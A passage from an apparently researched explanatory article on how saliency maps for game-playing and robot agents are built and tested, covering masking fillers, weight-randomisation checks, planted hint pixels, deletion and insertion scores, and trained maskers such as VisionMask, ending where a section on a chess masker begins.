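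The same thing happens when a researcher switches an object off during play. Older frames in the stack still show the object until the fourth new frame arrives, about a quarter of a second later. The simplest remedy is to hide the object from the start of the game or ignore the first few decisions after switching it off.

Agents with memory, such as those of Greydanus and colleagues, can remember an object from earlier frames, so there is no fixed number of frames to remove it from. Masking the object in many consecutive frames stops the agent from remembering it, but the masked frames also affect the agent's memory and may put that memory in a state that never occurred in training. If the agent is playing while the frames are masked, its different actions soon lead to a different situation, and comparing its outputs with those from normal play no longer isolates the effect of the object.

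Replaying a recorded game avoids this last problem. The researcher feeds the same frames to the network twice, once unaltered and once with the object hidden in the last n frames, and compares the network's outputs on the final frame. Repeating this with n = 1, 5 and 20 shows how long the network can rely on its memory of the object. Measuring how many points the agent would lose still requires playing complete games.

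Greydanus and colleagues also tested the agent's memory directly by shrinking its values by 1% and measuring how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They caution that the policy might be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. A fair comparison would disturb the network's picture input by a similar amount at that same moment.

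### Taking pieces off a chessboard

A chess piece is easy to remove, and the position that remains is usually valid, but it often has a different best move. Hammersborg and Strümke reject this kind of method for chess because moving even one piece usually changes the nature of a position, however similar the two boards look.

When occlusion sets a piece's inputs to zero, the network can't distinguish the hidden piece from an empty square. Pálsson describes occlusion this way and gives an example from Breakthrough, a game in which each side tries to get a piece across the board. One input plane marks the active player's pieces and another marks the opponent's. A zero in both planes means the square is empty, so the encoding can't represent "there may be a piece here". AlphaZero's chess encoding has the same limitation, with twelve planes instead of two.

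AlphaZero's input also includes the last eight positions, which creates the same difficulty as stacked frames. If a researcher deletes a knight only from the current position, the history suggests that the opponent has just captured it. If the researcher deletes it from all eight, any capture the knight made during that time becomes impossible to explain. Researchers also need to check information that isn't tied to a square, such as castling rights. If they delete the rook on h1, the board contradicts the plane indicating that White may still castle with it.

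Removing a piece other than a king can also make a position illegal. If it is White's turn, for example, a researcher can't remove a piece that is shielding Black's king from attack, because Black would then have ended its last move in check, which the rules forbid.

Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, uses Shapley values to divide Stockfish's estimate of White's winning chances among the pieces. The method removes up to 10,000 combinations of pieces from each position and handles illegal boards as follows:

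1. Never remove a king.
2. If a position is illegal, give the move to the other side.
3. If it is still illegal, for example because both kings are in check, score it as a draw (0.5).

The second step changes whose move it is, which can decide a chess game. The third is far from neutral when one side is winning. Suppose White's chances are 0.9 with a certain piece on the board, and removing it leaves a position that is illegal whoever moves. The piece then appears to be worth 0.4, although Stockfish never evaluated the position without it. Stockfish also had 5 seconds for each original position but only 0.1 seconds for each altered one, so some differences may come from the shallower search.

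Even legal removals can give a piece surprising credit. In one of Spinnato's examples, Black is winning and White's own pawn on f4 counts in Black's favour, because White could deliver checkmate in several of the altered positions where the pawn has been removed. This might teach a player something about the pawn, but Spinnato notes that many altered positions can't be reached from the original game.

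General methods designed for pictures do not account for the rules of chess. *Some Chess-Specific Improvements for Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps* (Fritz and Fürnkranz, 2021) proposed corrections specific to the game.

Moving a piece is an alternative to removing it. The thesis *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* uses this to estimate the importance of kings, and tests the method on 102 chess puzzles. Moving a king shows how much its location matters, not how much the piece is worth, so its score can't be compared directly with the score for a removed piece.

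*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) describes a wider set of changes for studying Leela. A program adds a pawn to an empty square, removes a pawn, or moves another piece, one change at a time, and discards illegal positions. This gives a few hundred candidates for a typical position, which the program then filters. Adding pawns lets researchers test empty squares, which maps based on removal can't cover. The changes often spoil the best move for an obvious reason, such as a new enemy pawn attacking the piece's destination square.

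A deep search by a strong chess program can help interpret such edits. If the original move is still best but the network now prefers another, the network was relying on something the move didn't require. If the best move has changed but the network still plays the old one, it has missed something important. If both have changed, the network may be playing the new position well, so its change of move is weak evidence of why it chose the original one.

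### Missing information or an unfamiliar picture?

An agent may play badly with a mask because it lacks information or because the mask itself is unfamiliar. A matched control helps to separate the two. The researcher masks something the agent doesn't use, with the same size, contrast and movement, and compares the losses:

loss from missing information ≈ loss with the object masked − loss with the control masked

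If masking the ball lowers the score by 20 points and the control lowers it by 4, about 16 points of the drop come from the missing ball. This estimate is rough because the two kinds of damage don't necessarily add up. The subtraction also fails if the control alone brings the agent to the lowest possible score, because masking the ball then can't lower it further.

A control for painting out the ball has to remove something visible that the agent ignores. Painting the background colour over empty court doesn't work as a control because it changes nothing. Researchers rarely know in advance what an agent ignores, but they can create such a region during training. Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents with random values in a few pixels at the top of the screen. Those pixels carried no information about the game, and the agents had seen them take many different values. If masking them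 makes such an agent play worse, the mask itself is causing the problem.

Researchers can also compare several replacements. If a grey patch makes the agent's performance collapse but a background fill and random substitutes don't, the patch itself probably caused the collapse, rather than the information it removed. But replacements differ in how much information they remove, so a mask that has no effect may have failed to hide the object. To check for this, researchers can train a separate network to locate the object on masked screens. If the network succeeds, the masked screens still contain information about the object's location.

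In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) test policies that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They cover the target object, the gripper, the robot's body or the background with surrounding background, black or a mosaic. Replacing the target object with background caused the largest average drop in success for two of the models, about 76 percentage points for π0.5 and 60 for OpenVLA-OFT. A black or mosaic patch looks stranger than plain background but still marks where the object is, so the result suggests that losing the object's location did more harm than the strange appearance of a patch.

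For a third model, OpenVLA, hiding the whole robot lowered performance by about 69 points, and hiding the target object lowered it by about 48. This comparison is harder to interpret because a robot usually takes up more of the picture than the object it handles. Hiding a control patch as large as the robot would show how much of the difference comes from size.

Shi and colleagues also blocked parts of the input inside the network. Performance fell by 95.9 points when they stopped π0.5 from using the image while it generated actions, but by only 1.3 when they blocked the instruction at that stage. In OpenVLA, it fell by 70.5 points when they blocked the prompt and by 0.4 when they blocked a single newline symbol. The small drops show that blocking isn't harmful in itself, although a newline is much shorter than a whole prompt. Shi and colleagues warn against equating failures under such blocking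 with failures in naturally unfamiliar situations.

A medical study shows how much a filler can distort a test. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested saliency maps for a network that classifies breast scans. They removed the patches each map ranked highest and averaged the network's confidence as patches were removed, so a lower average indicates a better map.

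| Filler | Random order | Best map |
|---|---|---|
| Black, far outside the normal brightness range | 0.355 | 0.346 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 |
| Patch excluded from the network's calculation | 0.512 | 0.336 |

With the extreme black, the best map did hardly better than choosing patches at random. The black patches lowered confidence wherever they were, which hid the differences between maps. Excluding patches altogether separated the maps much better. This works because the network is a transformer, which processes an image as separate patches and can leave some out. The convolutional networks in many Atari agents need a number for every pixel, so researchers still have to choose a filler.

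### Retraining on masked inputs

A researcher can make a mask familiar to an agent by training a new agent with it. Hooker and colleagues introduced this approach for image classification in 2019 as ROAR ("remove and retrain"). ROAR overwrites the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest, trains a new network on the altered images and measures how much accuracy falls. Poolpol and colleagues recount that several saliency methods did hardly better than a random ranking.

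Retraining a game-playing agent can show what information the game requires, but it can't show what the original policy used. The retrained SCoBot played Pong well without the opponent's position, while the original's performance collapsed without it. Testing only the retrained agent would have missed the original's dependence on that information.

The two tests are most informative together. If the original agent fails with the mask and the retrained one succeeds, the game doesn't require the missing information. Matched controls are then needed to tell whether the original agent needed that information or was disrupted by the mask itself. If both fail, the game may require the information, or training may have gone wrong, as it did for the Kangaroo agents that never discovered the reward for climbing. If the original agent succeeds and the retrained one fails, the problem is in the training,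 since the original agent's success shows that the masked game is playable.

Retraining also makes leaks more serious. An agent trained with a grey square over the ball can learn to follow the square. Its success would then wrongly suggest that Pong can be played without knowing where the ball is. Poolpol and colleagues note that later research found fixed replacement values could distort ROAR's results, which led to methods that use more natural replacements.

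| Choice | Characteristic error |
|---|---|
| Blur | Nearly deletes small objects but barely changes the inside of large ones |
| Constant grey | Adds edges and can still mark the object's position |
| Background colour | Implies that nothing is there, and may leave an outline |
| Substitute from other play | Restores the information or creates an unusual combination |
| Object not drawn | Implies absence, while the object's effects still reveal it |
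| Masking only the newest frame | Leaves the object in older frames or in memory |
| Chess piece removed | Creates a different position, sometimes an illegal one |
| Chess piece moved | Measures the importance of its location, not its presence |
| Retraining with the mask | Describes a new policy, which may learn to use the mask |

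## Checking the saliency method against the network

Even a good mask can produce a misleading map, because the saliency method still has to convert the network's responses into brightness, and the result may depend more on the screen than on anything the network has learned. Researchers can check for this by scrambling the network's weights, by training an agent to depend on something they chose in advance, or by masking parts of the screen in the order the map ranks them.

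### Randomising the weights

An edge detector outlines the objects in a picture. On a Breakout screen it marks the ball, the paddle and the bricks, which is what a player would expect from a saliency map. But it would draw the same picture for an expert agent and an untrained one, because it doesn't use the network. A saliency method can have the same fault to a lesser degree, and nobody can detect it by looking at a single map.

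Adebayo and colleagues introduced a test for this in 2018, for image classifiers. Huber and colleagues applied it to Atari agents:

1. Draw the map of a screen using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and draw the map of the same screen again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, redraw the map, and continue until no trained weights are left.
4. Compare each new map with the first.

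If the map hardly changes, it doesn't describe the trained policy.

Huber and colleagues measured whether the maps rank the pixels in the same order, look alike in small windows, and have the same edges. Pairs of random maps averaged below 0.04 on each of the three measures, so a high value indicates similar maps. Because randomising a network can turn a map into its negative, they compared the first map with both each new map and its negative, and kept the higher similarity.

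Huber and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 screens from each of four games. Most of the methods clearly depended on the trained weights. The main exception was the blur map of Greydanus and colleagues, which changed comparatively little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer has the most direct influence on the action. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference. But when Huber and colleagues scored each pixel by its effect on the chosen action instead of on all actions together, the maps became far more dependent on the output layer.

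Some algebra suggests why. Suppose the output layer is a plain weighted sum, z = Wh, where h is the list of numbers it receives from the layer below. If blurring a region changes h by d, the policy score is

½ |Wd|²

where |·|² is the sum of squares. If W consists of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ², this score averages

½ m σ² |d|²

for an agent with m actions. The random weights affect only the overall brightness, and the pattern comes from how strongly the blur disturbs the lower layers. If blurring the ball changes h by a length of 3 and blurring a brick changes it by a length of 1, the ball will on average be nine times as bright, whatever the output layer has learned. With a single action and no squaring, random weights can make either region positive, negative or close to zero, so the pattern changes.

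Unlike the original method, the modified one measures the change for only one action and doesn't square it. Huber and colleagues attribute the improvement to the focus on one action. Testing a version that focuses on one action but still squares the change would show how much of the improvement comes from each modification.

LIME, which gives a single score to each patch of similar pixels, did well on two of the similarity measures, but its maps kept nearly the same edges throughout. Huber and colleagues think this is because LIME divides a given screen into the same patches every time, so the borders stay the same even when the scores change. Some similarity is harmless in other methods too. For example, a blur map is dark in uniformly black areas for any network, trained or not.

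Passing the test doesn't prove that a map is faithful. If bright and dark were swapped in a faithful map, it would mark the least important pixels as the most important. Randomizing the network's weights would still change its ranking of the pixels exactly as much as the original map's, so it would pass equally well. Huber and colleagues use the test only to identify methods that don't work.

### Planting a known dependence

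A researcher who trains an agent to rely on a known part of the screen knows what a correct saliency map should show. Greydanus and colleagues did this with "hint pixels". They trained new agents to predict the actions of a strong expert agent. For the "overfit" agents, a few pixels at the top of every frame encoded the expert's most probable action. The control agents received random values in the same pixels, so they had to use the rest of the screen.

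Training stopped after 3 million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human level. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the blur maps differed clearly in all three games they tried.

Planting a feature is harder with a game-playing agent than with an image classifier. Huber and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how an agent that plans for long-term reward should react to an artificial mark on the screen. Greydanus and colleagues avoided the problem by training their agents to imitate, so their result doesn't cover agents that learned from reward.

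The test was also easy for a blur map because the hint pixels stay in one place, contain the whole answer, and are small enough that a blur practically erases them. A method that finds them could still miss a dependence on a large object, or on either of two objects that give the same information. The researchers inferred the dependence on hints from how they had trained the agents. Giving a trained agent false hints would measure this dependence directly, because an agent that relies on hints should start making the wrong moves.

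Greydanus and colleagues then asked 31 university students to watch videos of an overfit agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The students had to say which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 11 students (35.5%) | 18 students (58.1%) |
| Overfit agent | 15 (48.4%) | 8 (25.8%) |
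| Can't tell | 5 (16.1%) | 5 (16.1%) |

They also asked the students what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. For the overfit agent, 67.7% named the ball without the maps, and the same share named the hint pixels with them. For the control agent, the share who named the ball fell from 41.9% to 32.3% with the maps, probably because the map showed that the agent also tracked the paddle and the bricks.

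Every student saw the plain videos first, and no comparison group watched them twice, so a second viewing may account for some of the improvement. Most of it probably came from the maps, since students who changed their minds generally mentioned the "green dots" that the first agent was attending to. Still, 13 of the 31 chose the wrong agent or couldn't tell, even though the maps highlighted a planted feature.

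The study measured whether people can use a map already known to be right, so it can't show that they would notice a wrong one. If someone had swapped the two agents' maps, many of the students would presumably have picked the overfit agent for the same reason.

### Deleting and inserting regions

Most agents have no planted dependence to look for, but researchers can still test how a map ranks the regions of the screen. For the deletion score, they start with the full screen and mask the regions one after another, beginning with the most salient. For the insertion score, they start with everything masked and restore the regions in the same order. After each step, they record the network's output for the original action.

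With n regions, let Dₖ be the output when the top k are masked and Iₖ the output when only the top k are visible. Both scores are areas under a curve:

deletion = (½D₀ + D₁ + … + Dₙ₋₁ + ½Dₙ) / n

insertion = (½I₀ + I₁ + … + Iₙ₋₁ + ½Iₙ) / n

If the map ranks the regions well, the output should fall quickly in the deletion test and rise quickly in the insertion test. A good map therefore has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

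For example, suppose a Pong agent moves up with probability 0.9 when it receives the full screen and 0.1 when everything is masked. The ball contributes 0.4 to the difference, the agent's own paddle 0.2, the opponent's paddle 0.1, the displayed score 0.1 and the background nothing. A map that ranks them in this order gives:

| Regions masked or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
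| Deletion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Insertion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.68 |

A map with the reverse order would get 0.68 for deletion and 0.32 for insertion. Because each region contributes separately here, the two areas add up to 1 for any map, so both tests always rank maps in the same order.

They can disagree when regions are redundant. Suppose instead that the agent gains 0.4 if either the ball or the opponent's paddle is visible, and nothing more if both are. The agent's own paddle contributes 0.3 and the displayed score 0.1.

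| Map's ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A: ball, own paddle, displayed score, background, opponent | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| B: ball, opponent, own paddle, displayed score, background | 0.44 | 0.64 |

The ball and the opponent's paddle give the network the same information. Map B does better on deletion because following its ranking removes both early. Map A does better on insertion because the opponent's paddle adds nothing once the ball is visible.

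### A benchmark on four Atari games

Huber and colleagues used insertion to compare five saliency methods that alter the screen. They left out deletion because it too closely resembles the way these methods make their maps. Two of the five were the blur map and SARFA. The others were:

- Occlusion Sensitivity, which slides a square patch of one colour across the screen and records how the chosen action's Q-value changes.
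- RISE, which applies thousands of random masks and scores each pixel by the Q-values of the masked screens in which it was visible.
- LIME, which deletes random combinations of patches and fits a simple model, usually linear, that predicts the Q-value from the patches that remain. The benchmark includes three ways of dividing the screen into patches.

They trained a DQN agent for each of four games. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well but Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite badly. For each game, they used 1,000 screens and restored 84 of each screen's 7,056 pixels at a time.

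They recorded two outputs. The first was the chosen action's Q-value divided by its Q-value on the full screen, which tests how well a map explains the agent's estimate of its situation. The second was the advantage, here the action's Q-value minus the average over all actions, which tests how well a map explains the choice of action. The table gives the mean insertion scores with black as the masking colour, and the range for the three versions of LIME.

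| Game and output | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.47–2.83 | 0.53 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.64–0.94 | 0.06 |
| Frostbite, value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 2.71–5.12 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.26–0.28 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.02–1.11 | 0.56 |
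| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.13 |
| Breakout, value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 5.80–7.48 | 2.13 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.24–0.71 | 0.07 |

SARFA explained the choice of action best in three of the four games, but was well behind occlusion on value in all of them. Occlusion was the best method for value in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, and LIME was the best for both action and value in Breakout. Researchers therefore need one map to explain why an agent chose an action and a different one to explain why its value estimate is high.

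These results hold when the hidden pixels are black. When Huber and colleagues filled them with random noise instead, random maps explained the advantage better than all five methods in Frostbite and Space Invaders.

In the Ms. Pac-Man saliency maps that Huber and colleagues looked at, SARFA never highlighted the displayed score, while the other methods frequently did. They find this reasonable because the score shows how well the game is going, but under the rules a player doesn't need it to choose a move. An agent may still use the score, however, as the Amidar agent's trouble with altered scores suggests. The insertion results are therefore better evidence for SARFA than its failure to highlight the score.

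A high value score may mean that the top pixels pushed the agent's estimate far above the original rather than reproducing it. Every value curve ends at 1, so a mean of 3.08 suggests that many partly restored screens received much higher estimates than the full screen. The Ms. Pac-Man agent's Q-values were around 1 on some screens and around 50 on others, and dividing by a small Q-value can inflate the score.

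The researchers also tuned the methods on the same test they used to compare them. They tried 4,918 combinations of settings and, among those that took at most three seconds per map, kept the ones with the best insertion scores. This gave each method a fair chance, but the results may not carry over to a different test. The researchers warn against the usual alternative of adjusting the settings by hand until the maps look reasonable, because it can produce convincing maps that don't match the agent.

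### Removing a piece and playing on

An insertion score describes the network's output at one moment. In a board game, a researcher can also remove a piece, let the agent finish the game and record who wins. Pálsson and the thesis supervisor, Yngvi Björnsson, did this on a five-by-six board with Breakthrough, a game without draws in which players race to get a piece to the other side.

The researchers trained an agent similar to AlphaZero and took 10,000 positions from games it played against itself. Seven saliency methods ranked the pieces of the player to move by their influence on the network's evaluation of the position. For each method, they removed the highest-ranked piece and had the agent play both sides from there. They repeated this with the lowest-ranked piece.

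Besides occlusion and LIME, the methods included Shapley value sampling, which estimates Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which inputs can be added. The other four use the network's internals. Gradient × input multiplies each input by its gradient. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients between an empty board and the actual one, and GradientShap averages over several starting points. DeepLIFT passes the differences from an empty board back through the layers.

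The table shows how often the player to move won from positions that the network rated as even (an average evaluation of 0.00) and as nearly won (0.90).

| Method | Even, highest removed | Even, lowest removed | Nearly won, highest removed | Nearly won, lowest removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 51% | 51% | 90% | 90% |
| Occlusion | 31% | 46% | 50% | 91% |
| LIME | 34% | 55% | 51% | 91% |
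| Shapley value sampling | 38% | 58% | 51% | 90% |
| Gradient × input | 49% | 52% | 66% | 91% |
| Integrated Gradients | 38% | 43% | 56% | 91% |
| GradientShap | 36% | 54% | 57% | 91% |
| DeepLIFT | 35% | 45% | 51% | 91% |

In even positions, removing the piece that gradient × input ranked highest hardly mattered. Removing the pieces that the other methods ranked highest lost the player between 13 and 20 percentage points. Removing a random piece would have been a useful comparison, because losing any piece could hurt.

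Playing the positions out also revealed errors that don't show up in the network's own evaluation. Removing the piece ranked lowest by occlusion should barely lower that evaluation, yet removing it from even positions lowered the win rate from 51% to 46%. The evaluation also predicted results imperfectly when no piece was removed. An evaluation of 0.45 corresponds to winning 72.5% of games, but players in such positions won only 64%.

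Removing the piece that Shapley value sampling ranked lowest raised the win rate to 58%. Pálsson suggests that removing the piece may help the player avoid zugzwang, a position in which every move makes things worse. That seems doubtful, because a player with fewer pieces has fewer harmless moves. The lowest-ranked pieces may instead have been in the way of the others.

The researchers looked for the smallest set of pieces that keeps a win. They started from positions where the player to move was a slight favourite, then removed that player's pieces one at a time, beginning with those the saliency method ranked least important, and measured the win rate after each removal. A better ranking should keep the win rate up for longer. LIME and Shapley value sampling kept it up longest, while occlusion and gradient × input did notably worse than the rest.

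Another test used unaltered boards. It measured how salient the winning piece had been four moves before it reached the far side, counting both players' moves. LIME and Shapley value sampling generally gave that piece a high score. Occlusion did worst, although the piece it ranked highest in even positions was the most damaging to lose.

Redundancy could explain this, because a player who is about to win often has several ways to finish, and removing one piece barely changes an evaluation that is already close to 1. One of the study's example positions fits this explanation. White can already force a win with two pieces, and Black's defender on b4 blocks some additional ways to win. Shapley value sampling and LIME gave that defender much more importance than occlusion did, because they also use boards with other pieces missing. Occlusion's low scores may therefore correctly measure the effect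 of removing a single piece.

Self-play results show whether a piece matters to the outcome when this agent plays both sides, which isn't quite the same as whether the network's evaluation relied on it. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a second model to predict the saliency scores from simple facts about each piece, and found that the most informative fact was how far the piece had advanced. A rule that ranks pieces by row alone, without using the network, might therefore do well in these tests. Randomising the network's weights would reveal such a rule, because its ranking would not change.

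### When faithfulness scores disagree

Shanklin and colleagues construct an example in which three accepted tests each rank a different explanation of the same output highest. A network's score is 20 when four features are present, and removing them one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each explanation assigns a number to every feature. The first test measures the average squared error of these numbers as predictions of the drops. The other two are sufficiency and comprehensiveness, applied to the two features with the highest numbers.

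| Numbers given to features 1–4 | Prediction error (lower is better) | Drop with only the top two kept (lower is better) | Drop with the top two removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but when only its top two features are kept, the network's score is just 1. Shanklin and colleagues sort eight published tests into three groups. The first group checks whether the explanation's numbers predict changes in the output, the second whether the output depends on the marked features, and the third whether those features are enough to support it.

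Which group of tests is relevant depends on the map's caption. "Hiding the opponent lowers this action's probability by 0.4" is a prediction. "The agent depends on the ball and the opponent's paddle" should be tested by deletion, which favours map B in the Pong example. "The ball, its own paddle and the displayed score are enough for this move" should be tested by insertion, which favours map A. If a researcher writes only that the bright areas are "important", any of the tests could apply, and the researcher could pick the one with the most flattering result.

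Rankings can also change within a single test. In the breast-scan study by Poolpol and colleagues, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had the best deletion scores. Rollout led by 0.001 when the deleted patches were filled with black, and Grad-CAM led by 0.004 when they were filled with the darkest value in the scan. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends on the design of the test, but these gaps are much smaller than the statistical uncertainty, so it is safer to conclude that the test can't separate these two methods.

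The choice of which output to explain had a larger effect. Grad-CAM normally draws a map for one diagnosis. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over all three possible diagnoses, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for removing patches in random order. The blur map combines the effects on all actions, which may similarly explain its weakness in the randomisation test. If one method maps a single action and another maps all actions, the difference in their scores therefore partly reflects that choice, not only the quality of the methods.

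Most of the methods that explain a single diagnosis highlighted the tumour in malignant cases, but their scores differed widely. In scans without a lesion, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout scored about equally well, although their maps looked different.

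## Masks trained to keep only what the agent needs

Deletion and insertion test a finished map. Researchers can also use the same requirements as a training goal. They train a second network, the masker, to hide as much of the input as possible while the agent still chooses the same action, and they use the part left visible as the map.

Zuo and colleagues did this with VisionMask, which trains only the masker and leaves the agent unchanged. Hammersborg and Strümke instead train the masker together with a new chess network, and call the result an information importance map. An unchanged agent may respond oddly to masked screens because it has never encountered them. Training the network on masked boards reduces this problem, but the network can also learn to infer the answer from the mask itself.

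### VisionMask: a masker for a frozen agent

VisionMask's masker is a network of a type designed to outline objects in photographs. It takes the screen and produces one mask for each action the agent could take, with a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Each mask mᵢ splits the screen s into two altered screens:

visible part = s × mᵢ + r × (1 − mᵢ)

remainder = s × (1 − mᵢ) + r × mᵢ

Here r is the filler, normally the background. The frozen agent receives both screens. Training adjusts the masker to reduce the sum of an action loss, an entropy loss and an area loss, with the last two multiplied by weights the researchers choose.

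For the action loss, let z(i, j) be the agent's raw score for action j when it receives only the part that mask i leaves visible. If the agent originally chose action a out of K actions, then

action loss = −(1/K) × { ln [exp z(a, a) / Σⱼ exp z(a, j)] + ln [exp z(a, a) / Σᵢ exp z(i, a)] }

The first fraction is the probability that the agent still chooses action a when it receives only what a's own mask keeps. The second compares a's score under its own mask with its scores under the other actions' masks. Suppose a Pong agent moves up. With the mask for "up", its raw scores are 2 for up and 0 for down and staying still, so the first fraction is 0.79. If up still scores 1 under each of the other two masks, the second fraction is only 0.58. Training keeps changing the masks until those for the other actions contain less evidence for moving up.

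The second fraction is questionable because it compares raw scores from different screens. If a mask raises all of the agent's raw scores by the same amount, the loss changes even though the agent's choice does not. Two of the six agents in the study are DQNs, whose raw scores are Q-values, so their masks may partly reflect how good the situation looks.

The entropy loss concerns the remainder. With p̃(i, j) as the probability of action j when the agent receives only what mask i hides,

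entropy loss = (1/K²) × Σ p̃(i, j) ln p̃(i, j)

This is lowest when the agent finds all actions equally likely. The area loss prevents the masker from simply leaving the whole screen visible:

area loss = (1/K) × Σᵢ |average of mᵢ − a_max|

Zuo and colleagues describe a_max as a maximum and want to allow empty masks for unchosen actions, but the printed formula penalises masks smaller than a_max as well as larger ones. With a_max = 0.1, an empty mask gets a penalty of 0.1, the same as a mask covering a fifth of the screen, so training pulls every mask towards the same size.

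### What the losses assume about the agent

The area loss assumes that the agent uses only a small part of the screen, and the researchers choose how small. In Super Mario Bros., they tried limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Deletion was 19.5% each time and insertion stayed within 0.1 percentage points, but the maps looked very different. They scored 79, 59 and 48 on a 100-point scale of how concentrated the saliency is. The faithfulness scores therefore give no reason to prefer one limit over another. A small bright patch partly reflects the limit the researchers chose, so it doesn't by itself show that the agent needs very little.

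The entropy loss assumes that an agent without useful information has no preference among actions, which may be false. For example, an agent might accelerate with a probability of 0.8 on an empty road in Enduro. Hiding more of the screen wouldn't change this, so the masker could reduce the loss only by leaving something in the remainder that counteracts the preference, such as a car that makes the agent steer. The car would then be missing from the map even though the agent reacts to it.

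Redundancy causes a different problem. The Pong policy that moves towards the higher of the ball and the opponent's paddle needs only one of them when the two are level, so showing just the ball satisfies the action loss. But the remainder still contains the opponent, and the agent can choose the same move from that, so the entropy loss pushes the masker to mark both. Like Shapley values, the resulting map can't distinguish this policy from one that needs both objects.

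The area loss seems to matter more than the entropy loss. When Zuo and colleagues added the entropy loss to the action loss in Super Mario Bros., deletion and insertion barely changed, going from 23.7% to 23.8% and from 56.7% to 56.5%. Adding the area loss as well improved deletion to 20.4% and insertion to 67.6%.

The filler also affects what the masker has to show. For Seaquest, Zuo and colleagues used empty sea together with the background of the oxygen bar, so a hidden bar presumably looks like an empty tank. In one example, the submarine is about to dive with a full tank, and the bar receives 53.5% of the importance. Removing half the bar made the agent stay at the surface. The masker has to show a full bar, because the filler would mislead the agent, but it can leave out a nearly empty one, because the filler looks much the same. An agent that surfaces because it has run out of oxygen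 could therefore have a map on which the oxygen bar is dark.

### How VisionMask scored

The researchers compared VisionMask with five other methods: LIME, RISE, the blur map, SARFA and Explainer, which also trains a masker but was designed for image classifiers. Besides deletion and insertion, they measured how often the agent chose its original action when it received only the visible part. Each table cell gives VisionMask's result and then the best result from the other five, in per cent.

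| Game | Same action (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | 95.9 / 92.2 | 20.4 / 18.9 | 67.6 / 49.0 |
| Enduro | 98.7 / 90.3 | 32.9 / 33.3 | 41.2 / 39.1 |
| Seaquest | 99.6 / 95.3 | 6.4 / 7.6 | 34.3 / 30.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.7 / 97.6 | 17.0 / 18.8 | 62.8 / 59.2 |
| VizDoom | 87.8 / 84.2 | 14.2 / 14.4 | 18.1 / 17.6 |
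| Highway driving | 98.1 / 97.6 | 19.8 / 20.0 | 25.8 / 25.6 |

VisionMask won every comparison except deletion in Super Mario Bros., where RISE did better. Although the test screens were new, VisionMask had an advantage because its action loss trains it directly for the measure in the first column and its entropy loss trains it for something close to deletion. The blur map and SARFA were not designed to serve as masks, and in Super Mario Bros. the agent kept its action on only 16.9% of screens when either was used as one.

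Maps that hide little also score well in the first column. With RISE, the agent kept its original action on 80.5% to 92.6% of screens, although the maps scored no more than 2 out of 100 for concentration. Zuo and colleagues note that such maps contain little information.

The margins in the last two games may be narrow because the agents give their actions nearly equal probabilities even on the full screen. An agent with no preference would give each action 14.3% in VizDoom, which has seven actions, and 20% in the highway game, which has five. VisionMask's deletion scores are almost exactly these values, and its insertion scores are only slightly higher. These two games use the DQN agents, and if their Q-values are close together, softmax gives the actions nearly equal probabilities. A good map would then have little room to score better than a poor one.

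In the study, 63 people also looked at nine screens from Super Mario Bros., Enduro and Seaquest, each with the agent's action and VisionMask's map. Over 89% found the maps helpful. According to Zuo and colleagues' appendix, participants answered yes or no to whether the explanation matched their own understanding and was reasonable, which measures plausibility. They didn't have to predict what the agent would do next or tell VisionMask's map from a false one.

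Removing marked objects gives better evidence. In one scene, Mario moves left, away from a piranha plant that the map highlights. When the researchers removed the plant, the agent jumped right. In another, Mario jumps over a brick wall. Removing the wall changed the action, but removing the ground behind Mario, a useful control, did not. An Enduro example is weaker. The researchers removed most of the race track, and the agent switched from steering right to steering left. They conclude that the track's bend caused the original action, but the agent may have switched because the altered image was very unfamiliar.

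### A chess network that trains with its masker

Hammersborg and Strümke wanted a stronger guarantee. When they tried Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, on chess networks, it highlighted some important pieces, but it seemed safe to assume that the network also used the others. They describe their own method as "guaranteed to highlight exhaustively and exclusively the information used by the explained model".

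It works as follows:

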